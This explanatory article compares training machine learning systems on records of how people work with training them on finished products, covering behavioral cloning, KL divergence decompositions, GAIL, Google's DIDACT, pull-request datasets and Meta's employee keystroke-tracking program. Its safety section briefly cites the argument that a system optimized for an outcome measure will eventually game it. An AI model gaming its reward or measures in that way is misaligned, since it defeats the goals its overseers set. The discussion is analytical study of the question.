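# Imitating human processes versus imitating human artifacts in machine learning

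## What is the difference between copying how people work and copying what they make?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns by copying examples from people or other experts. Some examples are finished products, such as essays, programs, and pictures. Others show how a person worked, including the order in which they did things, what they changed along the way, and sometimes what they were thinking. Language models learn mostly from finished products, and researchers disagree about how much that leaves out.

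A program small enough to print in full makes the difference visible. It is a calculator in two files, adapted from an example in Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*:

```
# operations.py
def add(a, b):
    return a + b

# main.py
from operations import add
print(add(2, 3))
```

A programmer might produce those two files as follows. She first works out that main.py will need the add function, so operations.py has to exist before it. She writes operations.py, then opens main.py and types the print line. When she tests the program, Python stops with an error because "add" is not defined in main.py. She goes back to the top of the file, inserts the import line and runs the program again, and it prints 5. (In the original example everything works the first time; the failed test and the fix are additions.) The two finished files show no trace of the error. Zeng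 and colleagues call finished code the "terminal state" of an intellectual process, with the planning and debugging stripped away.

The two files are an artifact, a finished product of human work without the history of how it was made. The sequence of plan, edits, failed test and fix is a trajectory, a time-ordered series of situations and actions (or thoughts) that ends in a result. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write a trajectory as $(x_1, a_1), \dots, (x_H, a_H)$, where $x_h$ is the situation at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action and $H$ is the number of steps. A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produces for a learner to copy, though the "expert" need not be skilled.

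Process imitation trains a system to reproduce the distribution of trajectories, meaning which ones occur and how often. Artifact imitation, also called outcome-level imitation, does the same for finished products. A perfect process imitator of this programmer and her colleagues would forget the import line about as often as they do, then go back and add it. An artifact imitator would learn from finished files that already contain the line.

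Christiano observes in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who label images and translation systems copy translators, though few researchers think of either as imitation. Both are examples of artifact imitation, because the training data typically contain the label or translation but not how the person arrived at it.

### What a record of the work can hold

A process record captures some of what happened while a person made something, but never all of it. These records vary in how much they include beyond the finished product.

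The least detailed of these records is a revision history, a series of saved versions. *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (2022) collected over 2.5 million revisions of code and 2.3 million of ordinary text. Models that saw several earlier revisions predicted the next edit better than models that saw each edit in isolation. But a revision history doesn't show what happened between saved versions. If the calculator's author had saved a version only once the program worked, her history would contain no errors.

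An action log is more detailed, recording keystrokes, cursor movements, commands and test runs. Google has logged its engineers' operations on code for decades, and *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) describes DIDACT, a method for training models on those logs. Each training example pairs a state (a code file) and an intent (such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment) with the action the developer took. In one case, a developer deletes a parameter from a function, but other lines still refer to it. A model cannot determine from the current file alone whether to finish the deletion or undo it, but the recent edits show whether the developer meant to remove the parameter.

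Such logs are also intrusive. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models, saying the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition in protest (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta paused the program that June because it had exposed sensitive data to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*).

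Logs show what people did but seldom why. Spoken or written thoughts supply some of the reasons. The most familiar form is the reasoning trace, the written intermediate steps between a question and its answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. But people write solutions for a reader and may leave out their false starts. A think-aloud protocol, in which a person talks while working, records more of them. Le, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ScholaWrite*, recommend it as a supplement to their own data, the keystrokes of ten graduate students writing five computer science papers. Their logger ran only in the text editor, so it missed any outlining and brainstorming done elsewhere.

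Records of how people work could in principle include brain activity, measured with electrodes or a scanner. These measurements might capture a doubt that a programmer never put into words, but someone would still have to decode the signal to get a thought as specific as "the import is missing".

The line between process and product depends on how detailed the record is. Byrnes (2023) points out in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that each step an AI system prints is the outcome of a hidden computation. Similarly, a programmer's saved revision is one step in the history of a program and also the product of an afternoon's typing.

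### Behavioral cloning and generative modelling

Behavioral cloning turns demonstrations into questions with known answers. The question is the situation $s$ that the demonstrator was in, and the answer is the action $a$ that she took. The learner is a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, a function that gives a probability to each action available in situation $s$. Its parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. Training adjusts them to make the demonstrator's actual choices probable, by minimizing a loss that *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on scheduling problems, also uses. For $N$ recorded pairs it is the average of minus the log probability that the policy gives to the recorded action:

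$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

In the calculator session, one pair has the two files and Python's error message as the situation and the jump to the top of main.py as the action. The policy's loss on this pair depends only on the probability it gives the jump, not on whether the jump was a good idea. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

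Generative modelling starts from a collection of objects $x$, such as texts or images. It treats them as samples from an unknown distribution $q$ and looks for a model $p_\theta$ that can produce new samples like them. The usual loss for language models, as in *Anchored Diffusion Language Model* (2025), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gen}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the samples. Minimizing the loss means choosing the parameters that make those samples most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the training of language models this way, and describes their output as a simulation of the fitted random process, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

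When $x$ is an entire trajectory, the two formulas differ only by terms that training can ignore. The trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each response, such as Python's error message. The world's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore them, which leaves the cloning loss summed over the steps of the trajectory. *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer* (2025), a paper on robot control, defines behavioral cloning this way. Process imitation and artifact imitation therefore differ in their data, not in the mathematics of their loss.

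### The invented typist

Most language models break the probability of a text of $L$ tokens into a chain:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^l \mid x^1, \dots, x^{l-1})$$

Substituting this chain into the generative loss gives a sum with one term per token, where each term is the negative log probability of that token given the text before it. If we call the text so far the situation and the next token the action, each term is a behavioral cloning term. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) works out this correspondence formally, with language modelling as a special case of imitation learning. Foster and colleagues also treat next-token prediction as behavioral cloning.

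In this account, the demonstrator that the model clones types every text from the first token to the last and never goes back or deletes anything. In main.py, the demonstrator types the import line first, although the real programmer typed it last. The training procedure constructs these actions from the finished file, not from a recording of anyone typing.

The invented typist would delete nothing, but real writers behave differently. The students whom Le and colleagues logged added 118,960 words over the five papers and deleted 62,679, more than one for every two they added. In 57% of their sessions, they switched among three or more kinds of activity, such as generating ideas, producing sentences and clarifying earlier ones. These were ten computer science students at one American university, so they cannot represent all writers.

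The typist also works under conditions that no author faces. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that people spend hours or days writing much of the text on the internet, while a model must predict each next word on the fly. He concludes that prediction is harder than being a human writer, and that "imitator" is the wrong word for such models. Some commenters objected that the essay establishes what the training task is but not what kind of system it produces. That seems right, and "imitation" is a fair name for the training target as long as it isn't taken to describe what happens inside the model.

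Left-to-right order is a modelling choice. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the chain above "imposes a fixed ordering for text generation" and presents diffusion models as the alternative. These start from noise, or from a text with its tokens masked, and restore the whole sequence, which is no closer to how people write. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained a model that can insert, delete and move a cursor, as people do. But a program generates its training trajectories, typing the next token with probability 0.82 and otherwise jumping to an unwritten gap. To give the model practice in self-correction, the program also inserts a wrong token 5% of the time and deletes it immediately. Diab states that these settings do not come from human writing, so the model learns to imitate the program's editing process rather than a person's. The same finished text could be produced in any of these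 orders, so a model can match the text without matching how a person wrote it.

### Imitation or reward, steps or results

A system can also learn without examples to copy, from a reward, which is a score for what it does. Both imitation and reward learning can use a training signal about either steps or results. To learn to build calculators, a system could copy the programmer's recorded session, or copy only the two finished files. It could instead write its own programs and have a reviewer score every edit, or receive a single score at the end for whether the program prints 5. Feedback on individual steps is called process supervision, and feedback on the final result alone is called outcome supervision.

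DIDACT, which learns from logs of developers' actions, imitates steps, while a language model that learns from finished text imitates results. One of the methods that Uesato and colleagues tested rewards steps. A second model, trained on human judgments of individual steps, scored 96 candidates for each next step of a math solution, and the system then trained on the highest-scoring candidates. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) for the research organization Ought, gives MuZero as an example of rewarding results. MuZero reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data by learning which moves lead to reward.

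| | Signal concerns steps | Signal concerns results |
|---|---|---|
| **System imitates** | Process imitation: DIDACT learns to predict a developer's next action | Artifact imitation: a language model learns from finished text |
| **System earns rewards** | Process supervision: a second model scores each step of a math solution | Outcome supervision: MuZero learns from the rewards of play |

Writers on the subject often confuse these terms. Stuhlmüller and Byun define process-based systems by "direct supervision of reasoning steps" and count both human demonstrations and human feedback as supervision, which merges imitation with reward. Uesato and colleagues likewise call fine-tuning a model on human-written solutions "process-based", while fine-tuning on the final answers alone would be "outcome-based". One of their best-known comparisons, final-answer error rates of 23.5% and 22.3%, therefore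 sets a model rewarded for right answers against a model that imitated worked solutions. The models differ in both the training method and what was supervised, so we can't tell from the near tie what effect either difference had alone. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses "process supervision" more narrowly, to mean only the step-by-step labels that train a grading model, while the model that writes the solutions gets no reward training. Byrnes recalls needing many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to find out what one proponent of "process-based supervision" meant by the term.

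### Grounds of comparison

Process imitation and artifact imitation can be compared on data, robustness and safety. Sample complexity measures how much data a learner needs, as the number of training examples required to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. A demonstration contains more information than the finished artifact, but it is much harder to collect. Le and colleagues needed four months of logging to get the history of five papers, while finished papers are plentiful. Collecting process data is worthwhile only if the extra detail reduces the number of examples needed by enough to justify the added effort.

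Robustness concerns distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Foster and colleagues describe how, in behavioral cloning, a small early departure from the expert's behavior leads the learner into situations that the demonstrations do not cover, where it imitates less well and can stray further. An artifact imitator trained only on working calculators has no example of what to do about a missing import line, but a process imitator does if the record it learned from includes the mistakes.

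Much of the existing safety argument is about reward. Ought argues for supervising process on the grounds that a system optimized for an outcome measure will eventually find ways to game it. This concern about outcome supervision does not carry over directly to artifact imitation, where the system is trained to produce work that resembles human work. For imitators, the safety questions are whether people can follow and check what the system does, and whether copying human behavior or human products gives it human restraint as well or only human abilities.

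## Does matching the product mean matching the process?

A learner can reproduce people's finished work perfectly and still work quite differently, because many trajectories end in the same artifact. If the calculator's author had typed the import line first, she would have ended up with the same two files, so an artifact imitator couldn't learn from them how often programmers work each way.

To measure the gap, let $\tau$ be a trajectory and $x$ the artifact at its end. The trajectory determines the artifact, so $x = f(\tau)$, where $f$ keeps the final files and discards the rest of the session. Let $p$ be the distribution of human work and $q$ the learner's. Then $p(\tau)$ is the probability that a person follows trajectory $\tau$, and $p(x)$ is the total probability of all trajectories that end in $x$.

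### Splitting the error

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the learner's distribution is from the human one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

The formula averages the log ratio $\ln(p(z)/q(z))$ over outcomes $z$ drawn from $p$. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a coin is fair and a learner gives heads a probability of 90%, the divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.37, so the order matters. If the learner gives zero probability to something that people sometimes do, the divergence is infinite.

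The losses used in behavioral cloning and generative modelling both amount to the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) decomposes a language model's expected loss into this divergence plus the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Training cannot change the entropy, so lowering the loss means lowering the divergence.

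Because a trajectory fixes its artifact, the probability of the trajectory is the probability of the artifact times the probability of that trajectory given the artifact. In symbols, $p(\tau) = p(x)\,p(\tau \mid x)$, and likewise for $q$. The log ratio then splits into a sum:

$$\log \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + \log \frac{p(\tau \mid x)}{q(\tau \mid x)}$$

Averaging both sides over the trajectories that people produce gives

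$$\mathrm{KL}(p(\tau) \,\|\, q(\tau)) = \mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, q(x)) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\, \mathrm{KL}(p(\tau \mid x) \,\|\, q(\tau \mid x))$$

This is a case of the chain rule for KL divergence, for which *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) cites Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory. The left side is the process error, and $\mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, q(x))$ is the artifact error. The last term, which could be called the route error, is the average disagreement about how each artifact was made. Artifact imitation trains only on the artifact error, so it leaves the route error undetermined.

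The route error cannot be negative, so the process error is always at least as large as the artifact error. *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries* (2023) uses the same steps to prove the general rule that applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. A perfect process imitator is therefore also a perfect artifact imitator, but the reverse is not always true.

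Suppose that people produce a given essay by research 90% of the time and by copying it from somewhere 10% of the time, and that the same shares hold for every other essay. A learner writes each essay exactly as often as people do, but it copies 90% of the time and does research 10% of the time. Its artifact error is 0. Its process error, all of it route error, is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

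Other learners could produce the same essays with other habits:

| Share of essays the learner researches | Artifact error (nats) | Process error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as people do | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.76 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite |

Ten million more essays would not help to tell these learners apart, because each already gives every essay the right probability. The difference would show only on a topic with nothing to copy. The last row also shows that a larger process error does not always mean a worse learner, because KL divergence measures distance from human habits, whether good or bad. The learner that never copies has an infinite process error, since people sometimes do copy, yet most teachers would prefer it to the others.

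If the essays don't determine how the learner works, its design and training must. A language model that writes strictly from left to right can't go back and revise, so it gives zero probability to the programmer's real session. Its route error, measured against her keystrokes, is therefore infinite even if its programs are flawless.

### When the route is a distraction

Someone who only wants the essays may still do better by imitating the essays directly. A model has limited parameters and training, so it may not be able to eliminate every part of the error. Suppose that one model has an artifact error of 0.1 nats and a route error of 2, while a second has an artifact error of 0.5 and a route error of 1. Training on trajectories favors the second model because its total error is 1.5 rather than 2.1, even though the first model's essays are closer to human essays.

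Records of human work contain much detail that could use up capacity in this way. A model of the keystrokes that Le and colleagues logged would have to predict every word the students deleted and when they deleted it, even though none of this appears in the finished papers.

However, intermediate steps can also make the result easier to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which both effects appeared. It used a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its neighbors. One model predicted the final row directly from the first, while another predicted each row in between, one after the other. Finzi and colleagues scored each model by adding the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. With little computing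 power, the direct model did better, probably because the step-by-step model didn't have enough to work through all the steps. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and Finzi and colleagues think it had learned the simple underlying rule.

In the automaton, every intermediate row affects the final one. Much of what people do while they write doesn't affect the text, so the amount of computing power at which process data starts to help could be much higher for human records. It could be lower if someone first removed the irrelevant steps.

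### Matching situations without matching actions

Robotics researchers have studied a target between the finished artifact and the full trajectory. The learner is trained to pass through the same situations as the demonstrator but has no record of the demonstrator's actions. For instance, a video of someone pouring tea shows where the cup and the hand are at each moment but not which muscles the person tensed.

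The main methods descend from generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, designed for demonstrations that do include actions. GAIL compares the learner and the expert by how often each takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Ho and Ermon call this the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

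Here $P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ is the probability of being in situation $s$ at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later moments count less. Training alternates between two networks. The policy acts in a simulator, and a classifier learns to tell its situation-action pairs from the expert's. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy, with smaller penalties for pairs that look like the expert's, and the cycle repeats. Apart from an optional term that encourages randomness, this procedure minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, between the two occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, describes GAIL in the same way.

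GAIL thus imitates by rewarding the policy for resembling the expert, whether or not the expert does the task well. In Ho and Ermon's simulations, the experts were policies they had already trained, not people. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Ho and Ermon attribute cloning's weakness to small errors that build up over a trajectory. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed less data than GAIL.

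Matching the occupancy measure determines the actions if the expert's choices depend only on the current situation. Ho and Ermon cite a proof that exactly one such policy belongs to each occupancy measure. Without that condition, the occupancy measure leaves some of the process undetermined. Suppose two commuters each turn left at a crossroads on half of their trips. One flips a coin every morning, and the other flips it once a year and keeps to the result. Over many years their counts of turns agree, but the first commuter's direction often changes from day to day, while the second's changes at most once a year.

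Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, removed the actions. Their classifier receives only transitions, or pairs of successive situations $(s, s')$, so the method can in principle learn from the many online videos that have no record of the actions. Several policies can produce the same transitions, and the method does not determine which one the learner acquires. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on its surroundings as the expert. In their tests, the method performed about as well as established methods that had access to the actions.

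How much does the learner lose without them? Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, answered with the same kind of decomposition as the one above. Write $\rho_E$ for the expert's occupancy measure. If the learner and the expert have the same body in the same world, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi(s,a) \,\|\, \rho_E(s,a)) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi(s,s') \,\|\, \rho_E(s,s')) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s') \,\|\, \rho_E(a \mid s,s'))$$

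The learner's distribution comes first here, so the averages are over what the learner does. The last term measures disagreement about which action caused each transition. It is zero when only one action could have caused each transition. It can be large for a robot hand with more joints than it needs, because many combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

Yang and colleagues expected the gap to matter in most real tasks. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) disputes this for robots, finding that the physics of robot motion makes learning without the demonstrator's actions almost equivalent to learning with them, even where several actions can cause the same transition.

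For writing, the gap between product and process depends on how often someone saves the text and on what happens away from the screen. Snapshots taken every second would reveal a pasted paragraph, because it would appear all at once. They would not show whether a writer who typed the paragraph word by word was composing it or copying it from a book.

### Can predicting a text be harder than writing it?

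For some texts, matching the artifact is harder than matching the process, even though the artifact leaves so much of the process open. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky imagines pages that list a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. This takes almost no time, but if the hash function is good, there is no practical way to recover the text from the string. The person writing the page chooses the text, computes the hash and prints the hash first. A language model reads from left to right, so it has to predict the text from the hash, which means breaking the hash function. His other example is a list that gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, where the model has to factor a number that the writer produced by multiplying.

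A predictor with unlimited computing power would do equally well in either order, because the probability of a pair is the same whether one calculates it starting from the hash or from the text. Information theory alone therefore does not explain the difficulty. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order matters for predictors with limited time, if a certain kind of one-way function exists. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on them, but nobody has proved that they exist.

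A record of the process would remove the obstacle because it would show the author choosing the text before computing the hash. A model that learned from this record would only need to compute the hash from the text. Process imitation requires a learner to match more than artifact imitation does, but in a case like this it takes far less computation.

Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that to predict text is to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow", a phrase he borrows from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever's example, which Finzi and colleagues quote, is a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name when the detective reveals it, a model must work out who did it from the clues. The novelist may instead have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, without ever solving the mystery.

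Imitating artifacts does not always recover the process that produced them. The decomposition shows that a predictor gains from knowing about a cause only if the cause changes the probability of the words. Facts about the murderer do, because they affect which name is likely to come next. In the essay example, whether the author researched or copied does not change the probability of any word, so even a perfect predictor would not need to know which happened.

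### Whether real models meet the demand

The hash argument concerns what exact prediction would take. A real model may have a high loss on such passages and improve elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this by training a model the size of GPT-2 Medium, small by present standards, on 100 million random pairs of primes below 100,000 together with their products. In either order, a perfect predictor would have a loss of 17.64 nats per example. The model that read the primes first, in the order in which one would produce them, reached 22.2. The model that read the product first ended at about 30. It got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product.

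These products have at most ten digits, so an ordinary program can factor one almost instantly by trying the 9,592 primes below 100,000. The model did not learn to factor them, even though factoring was feasible and minimizing the training loss required it.

In other experiments, models learned inferences that nobody carried out when making the data. Finzi and colleagues gave a language model part of the starting row of a cellular automaton and had it predict the row four steps later. The program that made the data had all 32 starting cells and only needed to apply the rule, whereas the model had to make its prediction with some cells hidden. The model reached the best possible loss, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is consistent with trying every combination of hidden cells, of which there are 1,024 for ten cells and more than a million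 for twenty.

A second task required no such brute force. The data came from a table giving the probability that each of eight symbols follows each other symbol, and the model saw only part of the table. It learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence as it read, which the program that generated the sequences never had to do.

Pseudorandom number generators, programs whose output looks random but follows a fixed rule, fall between these cases. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) showed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to predict a simple family of these generators, including some with about four billion possible internal states. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extended the result to a harder family. For that family, the number of earlier outputs a model needed to reach 90% accuracy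 grew with the square root of the generator's modulus (the range of its internal values), so quadrupling the range doubled the number needed. Neither family is meant to be secure, which is probably why the models succeeded.

Pressure to predict better produces an ability only if there is a shortcut the model can find with the computing power it has. Extreme cases, such as hashes and products of primes, seem to be rare in ordinary prose. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models to predict text backwards, the loss was only 0.76% higher than forwards in English and 2.65% higher in French. The gap grew with the size of the model and the amount of text it could process at once. This comparison can't measure how hard the texts were to write, but a corpus full of such extreme cases would have produced a much larger difference.

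A model can learn a lot even when its loss is high. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the order reversed. Putting the final position first made the data harder to predict, because the model had to infer how the game had reached it. But by the researchers' measure, models trained on this format learned more reusable structure.

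Some reviewers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to his claim that the training task is harder than being human. They replied that being human has no fixed level of difficulty, since people can always get better at what they do. In the discussion, he endorsed a narrower reading, that the task goes on rewarding improvement past the human level. The hash and the primes support this reading. They refute the common argument that a model trained on human text cannot become smarter than the smartest people who wrote it, an argument that AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* also sets out to answer. They do not show that any particular model will get past that point, because, as one reviewer conceded, the lowest possible loss is weak evidence of the loss that a given system can reach.

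In discussing how a successful model works inside, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares models with people, whose brains also predict their next sensory input, though nobody would describe human thought that way. Yudkowsky expects the inner workings to differ from human thinking. He compares a predictor of human mistakes to an actress who knows a person well enough to imitate their errors without being prone to them herself. If a model learned to predict the text after each hash, it would match the artifacts better than any earlier model, but it would do so by breaking codes, which the people who wrote those pages never did.

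## How are human working processes recorded as training data?

A huge amount of finished code is available online, but the programmer's session with the calculator would normally leave behind only two files. To train a system on sessions like hers, someone has to log them as they happen, infer them from other traces or pay people to produce them. Companies and researchers have tried all three methods, and each misses different parts of the work.

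### Software logs

Google's systems store a snapshot of the code whenever a developer saves a file, and they keep the log of every build, the step that turns source code into a working program. In DIDACT, Google's method for training on these records, a model learns to predict developers' actions. Maniatis and Tarlow describe DevScript, a small language in which the model writes these actions. Renaming a variable is a single command in DevScript, even though it may change dozens of places in a file.

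In the example of the deleted parameter, the model also predicted that the next edits belonged in the function's documentation and in a statement inside the function. Google's researchers also started the model from a blank file and had it predict one edit after another. The model first wrote a working skeleton of imports, settings and a basic main function, then added features one at a time. Maniatis and Tarlow thought this order would seem natural to a developer, but they give no measurement of how closely it matched real sessions.

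Google used the logs to train a model to repair broken builds. *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes how Google assembled "resolution sessions", each running from the moment a build broke to the moment it worked again. A training example contains the error messages, the broken code and the difference between the broken code and the fixed code. For the calculator, that would be the error about "add", the faulty main.py and the inserted import line. The example would not include any other fixes the programmer had tried first, even though the logs were nearly complete.

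Google then gave the tool to a random half of its developers and compared the two halves for 11 weeks. Developers with the tool submitted about 2% more code changes per week. They also spent about 2% less time coding each change and about 2% less time on it after sending it for review. Johnston and Tang found no detectable difference in how often Google had to roll changes back or in how often automated checks found new faults such as memory leaks. This safety evidence is weaker because it compares changes that used a suggested repair with changes that did not, and developers chose which suggestions to accept. The experiment also can't show that process data made the tool useful, since it compared the tool with having no repair tool rather than with one trained on finished code.

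A second tool edits code in response to reviewers' comments. Google trained it on past comments, the code they referred to and the edits that developers made in reply. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023), in *Resolving code review comments with ML*, report that it addressed 52% of comments in testing, at a setting where about half of its suggestions were correct. In use, the tool made suggestions for about half of the relevant comments, developers previewed about 40% of the suggestions, and they applied 40% to 50% of those they previewed. Together, these rates mean that 8% to 10% of comments ended in an applied edit. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, give a consistent figure of more than 8%.

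By then Google's developers were accepting as many characters of code from AI completion as they typed, and Chandra and Tabachnyk observed that code authors were increasingly becoming reviewers. A model trained on the newer logs would therefore partly imitate people checking a model's suggestions.

### Pull requests

The nearest public equivalent to Google's logs is the pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared software project. It often comes with a report of the problem, a series of saved changes called commits, and comments from reviewers. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out that the commits show which files a developer changed but not how she found those files, what she read before editing, or how test results affected her revisions.

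daVinci-Dev tried to reconstruct the workflow behind each pull request. It collected the problem report, the full text of the relevant files before the change, and the edits in commit order. It arranged this material so that a model would find the files, read them, and then edit them. A language model wrote a summary of each pull request and replaced uninformative commit messages such as "fix" with fuller ones, so part of the reasoning in these records is synthetic.

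The team treated the files changed by each pull request as the relevant ones. The training data therefore doesn't show developers opening the wrong file and then looking elsewhere. The team also kept only accepted pull requests, which excludes most unsuccessful work.

The two resulting collections, which partly overlap, contain 4 million and 6 million pull requests and 68.6 billion tokens in all. The team trained language models on them and then fine-tuned the models on recorded sessions of AI agents fixing software. The test was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects in which a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The larger model, with 72 billion parameters, solved these shares of the problems:

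| Agent sessions used for fine-tuning | Without pull requests | With pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller public set | 38.0% | 46.4% |
| The team's own larger set | 56.6% | 58.2% |

The pull requests added 8.4 percentage points with the smaller set and 1.6 with the larger one. Switching to the larger set without pull requests added 18.6 points. On this benchmark, 0.7 billion tokens recording AI agents at work, with real error messages and test results, raised the score more than 68.6 billion tokens of rebuilt human work.

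An earlier method, Kimi-Dev, also drew on pull requests but taught models to find files and edit them as separate skills. With the smaller fine-tuning set, it scored about 46%, the same as daVinci-Dev, but it had trained on more than twice as many tokens. Keeping the steps together may therefore make the data more efficient, although the two methods differ in other ways. A cleaner test would compare a model trained on the rebuilt workflows with one trained on the finished code from the same pull requests, but the team's comparisons do not include this test.

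The broader of the two collections still contains developers' names, which the team acknowledges a model could memorize. Recording employees' screens raises a more serious privacy problem, because the developers had at least published their work.

### Recording people at their computers

In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a program that tracked what employees in the United States did on their computers, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The software logged keystrokes and mouse activity and took some screenshots, but only in designated work apps and websites, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. Meta told staff that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown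 menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Finished documents are little help with these skills, because a spreadsheet doesn't show which menus its author opened.

The list of approved apps included Gmail, and employees asked how Meta would keep their health and financial information out of the data. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, told them they could not opt out on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta did not run the program in Europe, where privacy and labor laws prevent this kind of tracking.

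Mark Zuckerberg defended the program at a staff meeting in May. According to Digit.fyi, he said that models learn from watching "really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were, on average, considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. He also said that the company stripped out content as far as possible. That protects employees but probably makes the data less useful, because behavioral cloning requires a record of the situation as well as the action. A click on a menu, for example, means little without the words on the menu.

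The petition against the program eventually passed 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, Meta let employees switch the tracking off for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered a data exposure that included private conversations, which led Meta to pause the program. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) dates the pause to June 22. Turner's *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access* reports that a spokesperson told the BBC the company had no indication of improper access by employees.

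In mid-September, Business Standard reported that the program was suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the recordings were. An optional program would also produce different data, because it would record only volunteers, who would know they were being recorded and might work differently as a result.

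### Video without recorded actions

Public video offers many more hours of people working than any employer could record, but it lacks a record of their actions. A viewer can see a menu open but can't tell whether the person clicked on it or used a shortcut. Torabi and colleagues avoided the need for actions by using a method that compares successive situations. The alternative is to infer the actions with an inverse dynamics model, which works out each action from what the screen showed before and after it.

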